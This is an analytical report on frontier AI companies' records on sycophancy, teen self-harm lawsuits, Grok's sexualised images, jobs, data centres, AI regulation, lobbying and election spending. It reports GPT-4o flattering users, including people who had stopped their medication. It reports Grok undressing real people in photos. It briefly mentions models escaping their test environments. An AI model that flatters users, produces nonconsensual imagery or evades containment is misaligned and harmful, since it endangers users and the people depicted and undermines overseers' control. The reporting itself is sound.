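On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began praising almost everything users told it. It applauded bad business plans and encouraged people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI later traced the problem to a reward it had added during reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, so the new reward weakened the effect of older ones that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had warned before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the standard tests looked good and users in a trial preferred the new version.

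OpenAI began withdrawing a flattering version of ChatGPT three days after releasing it. The company added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when its other metrics were good. OpenAI gave up some commercial benefit by withdrawing the flattering version, since users had been more likely to return to it daily, according to the *New York Times*. The newspaper also reported that the head of ChatGPT told staff that October that a newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year.

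Advertising cannot explain the episode, because ChatGPT carried no ads in 2025, but a company that sells subscriptions also wants people to come back. Anthropic has the same technical problem and describes sycophancy as one of two main areas of its work on users' wellbeing. But most of its income comes from programmers and businesses, and a programmer soon notices when a model praises code that doesn't run. Anthropic therefore has a stronger commercial reason than OpenAI to correct flattery.

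### Young people and self-harm

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

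In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that scale, even a rare failure would affect many people. The figure doesn't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, since many of these people would have been in danger anyway and some may have found help through it.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and a teen version of ChatGPT the following August. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, describes tighter limits on content about self-harm and eating disorders, alerts to parents in some emergencies and a ban on suggesting that the chatbot has feelings for the user. He argues that OpenAI knows how to make its product less harmful and leaves adults with the worse version because harm is profitable. The teen version proves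 that OpenAI can change these features, but it doesn't prove that profit is the reason for treating adults differently, because adults can reasonably want a chatbot that discusses violence or plays a character.

Outside testers at the nonprofit Common Sense Media also found failures in five key areas when they tested the teen version, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

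OpenAI faces a growing number of lawsuits over harm to users. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's lawsuit that blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight states also sued that month, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the states' claims resemble those Meta settled in August over teenagers and social media. Oregon sued in November, seeking at least $2 billion and stronger safeguards, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). OpenAI takes in that much in about two weeks, so a single award of that size would hurt it less than a series of them or a court order to redesign the product.

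Other companies are in the same position as OpenAI. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits from families, including one whose 14-year-old son died after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it.

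Anthropic has less exposure because it does not offer Claude to minors. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that the company asks users to confirm that they are at least 18, looks for signs that they are younger and makes suspected minors prove their age. This protects some children, but Anthropic loses few customers as a result. Common Sense Media notes that relatively few teenagers report using Claude directly, and advises them not to use it for mental health support. In Anthropic's own tests in late 2025, its best model responded appropriately in 86% of long conversations about self-harm, up from 56% for an earlier one. Because even that model sometimes failed, Claude would probably have caused some of the same harm if it had had ChatGPT's young audience.

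### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of X began posting photographs of women and asking Grok to undress them. Grok often did so and published the results under the original posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

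xAI had good reason to expect trouble, since it had marketed a "spicy" mode for generating images since August. It certainly knew of the problem by 5 January, when the British regulator Ofcom contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself (RTTNews). On the day of the deadline, xAI limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). This reduced the number of people who could make such images on X, but it also made the ability a paid feature.

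On 14 January, xAI went further and blocked everyone on X, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit images so that real people appear in revealing clothing (Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026)). A separate limit on generating images of real people undressed applied only where such images were illegal, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). In June, an investigation still found explicit images on the Grok platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

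The scandal has cost the company little so far. On 6 January, while it was still unfolding, the company announced $20 billion of new investment. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and had not yet made any findings.

Elon Musk's dislike of restrictions explains this case better than income does. Google and OpenAI also sell image generators to huge audiences. People have misused those too, but neither company let its chatbot publish such pictures on this scale. CNN reported that Musk had long complained inside xAI about "over-censoring", and that three members of its small safety team had recently left. Anthropic avoided the problem because Claude could not generate photographs, so its ban on intimate images was never tested in the same way.

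### Jobs

Anthropic's warnings about jobs are the starkest in the industry. In May 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push American unemployment to between 10% and 20%. In March 2026, Anthropic's own economists found no clear rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. They did find that people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this result was barely statistically significant.

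In 2025, economists at Stanford University found a similar pattern in American payroll records. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Both studies suggest that employers may be hiring fewer beginners, which would cause harm slowly and without visible layoffs. Neither study can fully separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as earlier overhiring by technology companies.

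OpenAI publishes more about what its models can do than about who loses work because of them. In GDPval, a test it introduced in 2025, experts compare a model's work with a professional's in 44 occupations. A model that writes a good legal memo can't necessarily replace a lawyer, who also has to find out what the client needs and answer for mistakes. Meta says less about job losses and presents AI as a personal assistant. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg criticised unnamed rivals who wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". Musk expects work to become optional and promises a "universal high income", without explaining who would pay for it.

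The remedies vary with each company's view of the problem:

- **Anthropic** has published proposals that range from grants for training workers to new taxes on AI and public investment funds. Amodei has suggested a "token tax" of about 3% of AI companies' revenue.
- **OpenAI** plans to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030 and to match workers with employers. In 2026 it also proposed a public wealth fund and trials of a four-day week.
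- **Google** has concentrated on training, including $1 billion over three years for American universities.

These remedies are small compared with the job losses Amodei forecasts. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $118 billion a year at recent rates, so a 3% tax on their revenue would raise $3.5 billion. If unemployment rose by ten percentage points, about 17 million more Americans would be out of work, and the tax would give each of them roughly $200 a year. AI revenue would presumably be much larger by then, but it would have to grow about a hundredfold for the tax to give each of them $20,000 a year.

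The companies warn about AI's ability to automate work, and they sell that ability to employers. In February 2026, OpenAI launched a platform for building and managing what it calls "AI coworkers". xAI aims to reproduce an entire software company with AI agents through its Macrohard project. In Anthropic's 2025 data, 77% of businesses' use of Claude through their own software involved handing over tasks rather than working through them with the model. Anthropic charges mostly by use, so it earns more as customers delegate more.

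Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarified the requirements for high-risk uses from 12 November. A customer that uses Claude to recommend whom to hire or dismiss must have a qualified person review the recommendation and must tell the worker that AI was involved. But the policy has no rule against dismissing a whole department and giving its work to Claude. No frontier developer is known to have such a rule, and it would be hard to write one that didn't also forbid ordinary gains in productivity. Amodei's candour about job losses may still help governments prepare for them, but it hasn't led Anthropic to turn down the sales that would cause them.

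### Data centres

A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour towards those costs. If a data centre buys another billion kilowatt-hours and the grid has spare capacity, the charge falls to about 9.1 cents. If the grid instead needs new plants and lines costing $300 million a year, the charge rises to about 11.8 cents for everyone, unless the data centre pays for the additions.

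Both effects occur in practice. A study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that American states with growing demand tended to have smaller price rises between 2019 and 2024. But growing demand raised costs in PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds an auction to pay power plants in advance to be available. Its independent monitor calculated that data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for the year from June 2025, or 63% of the total. That is about $140 for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it. Some of the demand behind the extra cost was a forecast, so customers may end up paying for power that planned data centres never use.

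AI companies made their main commitments on data centres' energy costs in early 2026. In January, OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy so that its Stargate data centres wouldn't raise local prices. In February, Anthropic made a more detailed promise to pay all the costs of connecting its data centres to the grid, bring new power supplies online and, until those were ready, estimate and cover any effect on consumers' prices. In March, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge to pay for the power and grid upgrades they need.

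Anthropic's promise to cover price effects matters because connection fees alone would not offset higher auction prices in a market like PJM. But Anthropic has to estimate what prices would have been without its data centres, and the estimate depends heavily on its other assumptions. The full promise also covers only data centres built for Anthropic. The company said it was still exploring what to do about capacity it leases in existing ones.

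Google has agreements with utilities in Indiana and Tennessee to reduce strain on the grid by moving some AI work to other times or places when demand is high. Utilities build enough capacity for the busiest hours of the year, so a data centre that can cut its use during those hours requires fewer new power plants. This works better for training, which can often be delayed, than for customers' questions, which usually need an immediate answer.

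The utility Entergy is building three gas plants for Meta's largest planned data centre, in Louisiana. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, but the plants could run for 30 or more, so other customers may have to pay for them if Meta leaves.

Communities also weigh the promised jobs. When Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres in Texas and New York in 2025, it expected them to create about 2,400 construction jobs and 800 permanent ones. That is more than $60 million of investment for each permanent job. Local governments may also gain substantial tax revenue.

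The most serious local dispute is in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI powered its first Colossus cluster with gas turbines instead of waiting for grid power. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35 turbines in 2025, before the county had permitted any of them. The county later permitted 15. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and nearby neighbourhoods already had high rates of asthma. Tests commissioned by the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not cover ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

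Anthropic, which has made one of the industry's most detailed promises to its data centres' neighbours, now rents capacity in the Colossus clusters. Its rent helps to fund the site with the worst known dispute over local pollution.

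## What the companies ask of lawmakers and the White House

Most of frontier developers' promises, from testing dangerous models to covering their neighbours' electricity costs, are voluntary. Lawmakers could make them binding, and the leading developers have all said they accept some regulation. They disagree about how strict it should be, whether states may write it, and who could order a company to withdraw a model.

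### State laws and a European code

California's legislature passed the first serious attempt, SB 1047, in August 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. An early version also let the state's attorney general sue over poor safety practices before any disaster happened. Anthropic asked legislators to remove that power and drop a planned state agency. The legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he did not endorse it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the largest models, regardless of whether they were used for risky purposes.

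In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he had mixed feelings. Anthropic had found with its own safety framework that a fixed list of requirements could absorb most of the company's effort while missing the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its framework when that happens, but a legislature may take years to rewrite a law. He concluded that lawmakers should begin by requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results.

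SB 53, which California passed in 2025, took that approach. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill. In its endorsement, Anthropic noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar practices, and warned that without a law, developers might cut back on safety and disclosure as their models grew stronger. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a testing agreement with the federal government.

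Shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic said the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Less than eight weeks after that date, Anthropic openly dropped its own promise to stop developing models it could not make safe. SB 53 allowed this because it lets companies decide most of what they promise.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. After the legislature passed it in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, though its sponsors had written it to cover only large ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result. Amodei now lists RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, without mentioning the company's early criticism.

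The European code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, although Google warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

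| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | EU code (2025) | Ten-year freeze on state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | Signed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for other rules to count as compliance | Welcomed the final version | Signed | Had asked for relief from state rules |
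| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it | Signed, with reservations | Lobbied for it, according to the *Financial Times* |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once it had passed | Did not endorse it | Refused | Lobbied for it, according to the *Financial Times* |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Objected | Opposed | Not a model developer | Supported |

### Whether Washington should override the states

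The freeze in the last column was an attempt at federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. Companies that want preemption argue that they cannot efficiently follow fifty sets of rules for one model. Opponents usually object that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law, so overriding state laws could leave nothing in their place.

A 2025 proposal in Congress would have frozen most state regulation of AI for a decade. In an essay that June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urged Congress to write transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

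In December 2025, President Trump turned to an executive order (Federal Register, 2025), which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate trade between states. The order also told the Commerce Department to review state AI laws within 90 days. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* explains that states with laws the administration considers burdensome could lose some federal money, including part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needs judges or Congress to do so.

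In June 2026, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that paired preemption with federal safety rules. It would have restricted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general could have sued companies that broke the federal rules, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that the federal government could have frozen those lawsuits by filing its own.

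The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Congress that month not to preempt state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic could therefore still support preemption, depending on what it accepts as rigorous.

### From the June essay to the leaked bill

Amodei argued in his essay that transparency was no longer enough. He had concluded from Mythos that AI could threaten banks and essential services, and he expected biological dangers to follow. He proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which must pass technical tests before anyone can sell them. Outside evaluators would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable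 risks, with protections against political favouritism.

Anthropic had reason to care about those protections that same month, when the administration imposed export controls on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models and the company took them offline for all customers. Semafor partly blamed Anthropic, arguing that it had boasted so much about Fable's safeguards that officials were surprised when users got around them. The government lifted the controls around the end of June, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Anthropic had asked for a power to block dangerous models, and the export controls showed that the government could already do much the same without any independent test.

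On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of their safety rules as the FRONTIER Act. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly what a trillion-parameter model needs. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how the duties grow with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
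- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire an independent verification organisation, which has access to its unredacted records at any time.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require these verification organisations to hold a government licence. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. These rules partly address Karpf's worry about friendly auditors. But the organisation would judge a developer by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and someone who expects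 AI to cure most diseases could accept a great deal of risk under that test.

If a verification organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend the model's development, sale or internal use, and in an emergency can do so without warning the company first. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the company can challenge either. Breaking an order could cost the company $10 million a day for each violation, about 5% of what Anthropic earned per day in the third quarter. Deliberate violations would also be crimes, and executives may fear prosecution more than the financial penalty.

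In October, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the draft resembles the FRONTIER Act but weakens two of its main provisions.

| | Amodei's June essay | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private bodies that the Commerce Department licenses | Private bodies that register with the department but certify themselves |
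| Who can stop a model | The government, with protections against abuse | The commerce secretary, whose order the developer can challenge | A federal court, if the department persuades it |

The row on evaluators shows the clearest gap between what Anthropic said in public and what it put before Congress. In June, Amodei wanted the government to inspect evaluators and hold them to standards. Under the October draft, the Commerce Department could never set such standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors would then compete to offer developers the least troublesome inspections at the lowest price. The draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

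An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft AI safety bill represented the proposals the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

### The objections to the draft

Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department stop a model only if the department showed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face did far less damage than this threshold requires, so the department would have had to argue that a much worse incident was about to happen.

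The judge would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was "viscerally angry" about the bill.

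Calvin objected most seriously to the limits on states. Both bills would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, including much of SB 53 and RAISE, but would leave child protection laws alone. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that stopping a dangerous model would probably become harder than it is now. Only Congress, not the Commerce Department, could strengthen the rules.

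Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered these criticisms in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced. He said the company would rewrite its language on preemption to show that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. The damage thresholds came from California law, but he agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking models because officials could abuse that power, but accepted that the standard must not be so high that they never use it.

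Cimino compared the procedure to workplace safety law, under which officials ask a judge to stop an urgent danger. Mowshowitz replied that a judge can issue such an order before hearing from the employer. He said the government should be able to stop a frontier model first and argue later, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. The export controls make Anthropic's fear of abuse reasonable, but the FRONTIER Act addresses it by putting time limits on orders and making the secretary justify them, without requiring the government to win in court while the danger grows.

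Hashim praises the draft's rules on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act also has critics among safety advocates. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called for major changes to the bill. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Sources told Gold that only a Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance of passing before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

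### The White House accord

While Congress debated, President Trump asked the companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that they agreed each company should have:

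1. **Internal controls** that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that also assesses the controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that managers act on them.

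This is a sensible design, because people who build a safeguard may overlook its faults and managers may ignore an auditor who reports only to them. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duties or penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop stronger models. At Meta, the independence of the fourth layer would depend largely on Zuckerberg's restraint, because his votes decide who sits on the board.

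The accord had some effect. Within seven weeks, OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators and presented them as fulfilling it. No bill in Congress could have produced a result that fast, which is one of the better arguments for self-regulation. Companies also know their own systems and can change a failed control within days. The administration adds that regulation would slow an industry that has driven much of America's recent growth, and Trump has called talk of danger a hoax that helps China. ABC News notes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates some companies' models.

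However, self-regulation depends on companies that had just failed at it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu. The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

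OpenAI takes a position between these two. Its representatives told reporters in September that if the government will not regulate AI companies, the companies need independent auditors. The accord gave them something close to independent auditing. But a company that chooses its own auditor can also decide how much the auditor sees, as OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators show.

### What lobbying records add

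Federal law requires companies to disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise. From April to June 2026, Meta spent nearly $6 million, Alphabet $5.3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that the subjects it raised included export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September, and remained the biggest spender among the large technology companies.

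OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by POGO, a government watchdog. POGO seems to use a broader count than Issue One, since its figures imply about $6.1 million for the three companies in the second quarter, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million.

Lobbying records can't confirm one campaigner's claim to POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation, because companies lobbying for and against a safety standard may list the same subject. Letters, testimony and drafts are better evidence of what companies want.

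On that evidence, OpenAI has changed its position the most. In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. The next month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had privately pressed European officials to weaken the AI Act. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, which required no licence, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". By September 2026, he was again calling for independent tests before release. OpenAI has also objected to AI safety provisions in a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supports, and suggested a requirement closer to one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI can consistently support one federal test while opposing different state ones, but Altman's 2023 licensing proposal conflicts with his 2025 objection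 to prior approval.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in 2020 that AI needed to be regulated, but lobbyists for Google later pushed to stop states from regulating it. Meta has been more consistent, because it has openly resisted most of these rules.

### The price of Anthropic's position

Anthropic's support for regulation has damaged its relations with the Trump administration, apart from the Pentagon dispute. In October 2025, eight months before the export controls, Sacks accused the company of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Amodei replied with a long statement about how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on, including several of Trump's executive orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025).

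In its prospectus, Anthropic presents this hostility as a continuing risk to investors. The company might be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" because of its views on safety, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), which relays an Axios report that Anthropic had no plans to change its behaviour. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company also warned of lost revenue and disruption to its business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists Amodei's reputation among the risks. The risk of government action had already materialised when Anthropic lost the use of two models for part of June.

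### Do safety-oriented companies back rules that cost them?

If Anthropic's commitment to safety guides its politics, the company should support binding rules even when they are expensive to follow. It has supported more binding rules than its main rivals have, and often earlier. But the laws it backed most firmly cost it little to follow. The main downside of supporting SB 53, for example, was political. The law mostly requires what Anthropic was already doing, and the maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which the company earned in less than eight minutes in the third quarter.

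A power to block models could cost Anthropic far more. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order could stop a model for 90 days, which could cost the company more than $1 billion if the model was important. Amodei endorsed such a power in principle, when no bill was certain to pass, but Anthropic's draft then made the power much harder to use. Anthropic passes this test for transparency and political risk, but not yet for the blocking power, which would cost it the most.

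A more cynical prediction is that Anthropic backs rules that hurt its competitors more than they hurt Anthropic, and some of its positions fit. Export controls on chips weaken its Chinese rivals, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting them. Mandatory tests before release would burden Meta more when it publishes weights, which it cannot recall. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would revive the charge that Anthropic wants strict rules to protect its lead.

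Other evidence counts against that charge. SB 53 exempts small companies from its heaviest duties, which Anthropic cited as a reason to support it. Anthropic is also not the only company to seek rules that suit its own practices. OpenAI's proposal for California would have favoured companies that had signed the European code, including Anthropic and Google, over Meta, which had not. The leaked draft also offers no obvious advantage over other American developers, since it would make all their models harder to block.

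A simpler explanation fits Anthropic's record better. The company favours predictable rules that it mostly already meets, and it resists giving officials wide discretion over its products. The administration's treatment of Anthropic makes that caution understandable. But a court procedure that protected Anthropic from a vindictive official would also protect any developer that Anthropic considers reckless.

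## Company money in the 2026 US elections

AI companies and the people who run them can also help choose the lawmakers they lobby. In the 2026 midterm elections they did this mainly through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not donate to candidates or coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026).

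### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, along with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI. Fortune (2025) also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity among its first supporters.

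Public First, which campaigns for stronger safeguards, formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, so it can have allies in Congress whichever party wins. Citation Needed's *Networks* traces Leading the Future's use of this structure to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC.

Each network also has a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million. The sources of most of that money are not public, so it is hard to say who pays for the network. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* lists Dario Amodei, five other Anthropic employees and a Google employee among the publicly named donors to Public First's super PACs.

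| Donor | Whose money | Gift | Can it pay for election campaigns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The company's | More than $65 million to its own super PACs | Yes |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Their own | $25 million each to Leading the Future | Yes |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Their own | Among the largest gifts to Leading the Future | Yes |
| Anthropic | The company's | $40 million to Public First Action | No, under Anthropic's condition |
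| Dario Amodei | His own | $1 million to Public First | Yes |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Their own | More than $2 million to Public First | Yes |

Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI employees' donations tended to go to the same side as those of Anthropic's staff, so Brockman's gifts are a poor guide to what OpenAI's staff want. By the end of March, Anthropic's staff had given more than $880,000 directly to candidates and OpenAI's staff had given more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

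Meta runs its own political groups. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* names four, several of which Meta never announced. In June, the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* listed only $1.9 million of spending by the groups, and the two largest, with $45 million and $20 million, were dormant. Unspent money can still influence legislators considering an AI bill, because they know Meta could fund an opponent's campaign.

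Most counts of AI money leave out Elon Musk, the largest political donor who runs a frontier developer. He gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and mid-October, according to a *New York Times* figure cited in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026). That is more than three times what all the AI super PACs spent on House and Senate seats. Musk has many other political interests, so nobody can say how much of this money had to do with AI.

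### The condition on Anthropic's money

When Anthropic gave Public First Action its first $20 million in February 2026, Reuters reported that the money would back candidates who supported regulating AI. Two months later, Anthropic told the news site Transformer that it had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. The company disclosed this restriction only when a reporter asked about the law against political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic gave the group another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts are for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence any federal, state or local election.

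Educating voters can closely resemble campaigning. Public First Action ran an advertisement that said New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked voters to call him in support of AI safeguards. The advertisement doesn't necessarily count as political activity under tax rules, because it did not tell anyone how to vote.

Anthropic's gifts can also allow Public First Action to spend more of other donors' money on campaigns. A nonprofit of this kind may support candidates as long as that is not its primary activity, which usually means less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on education, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay within the limit.

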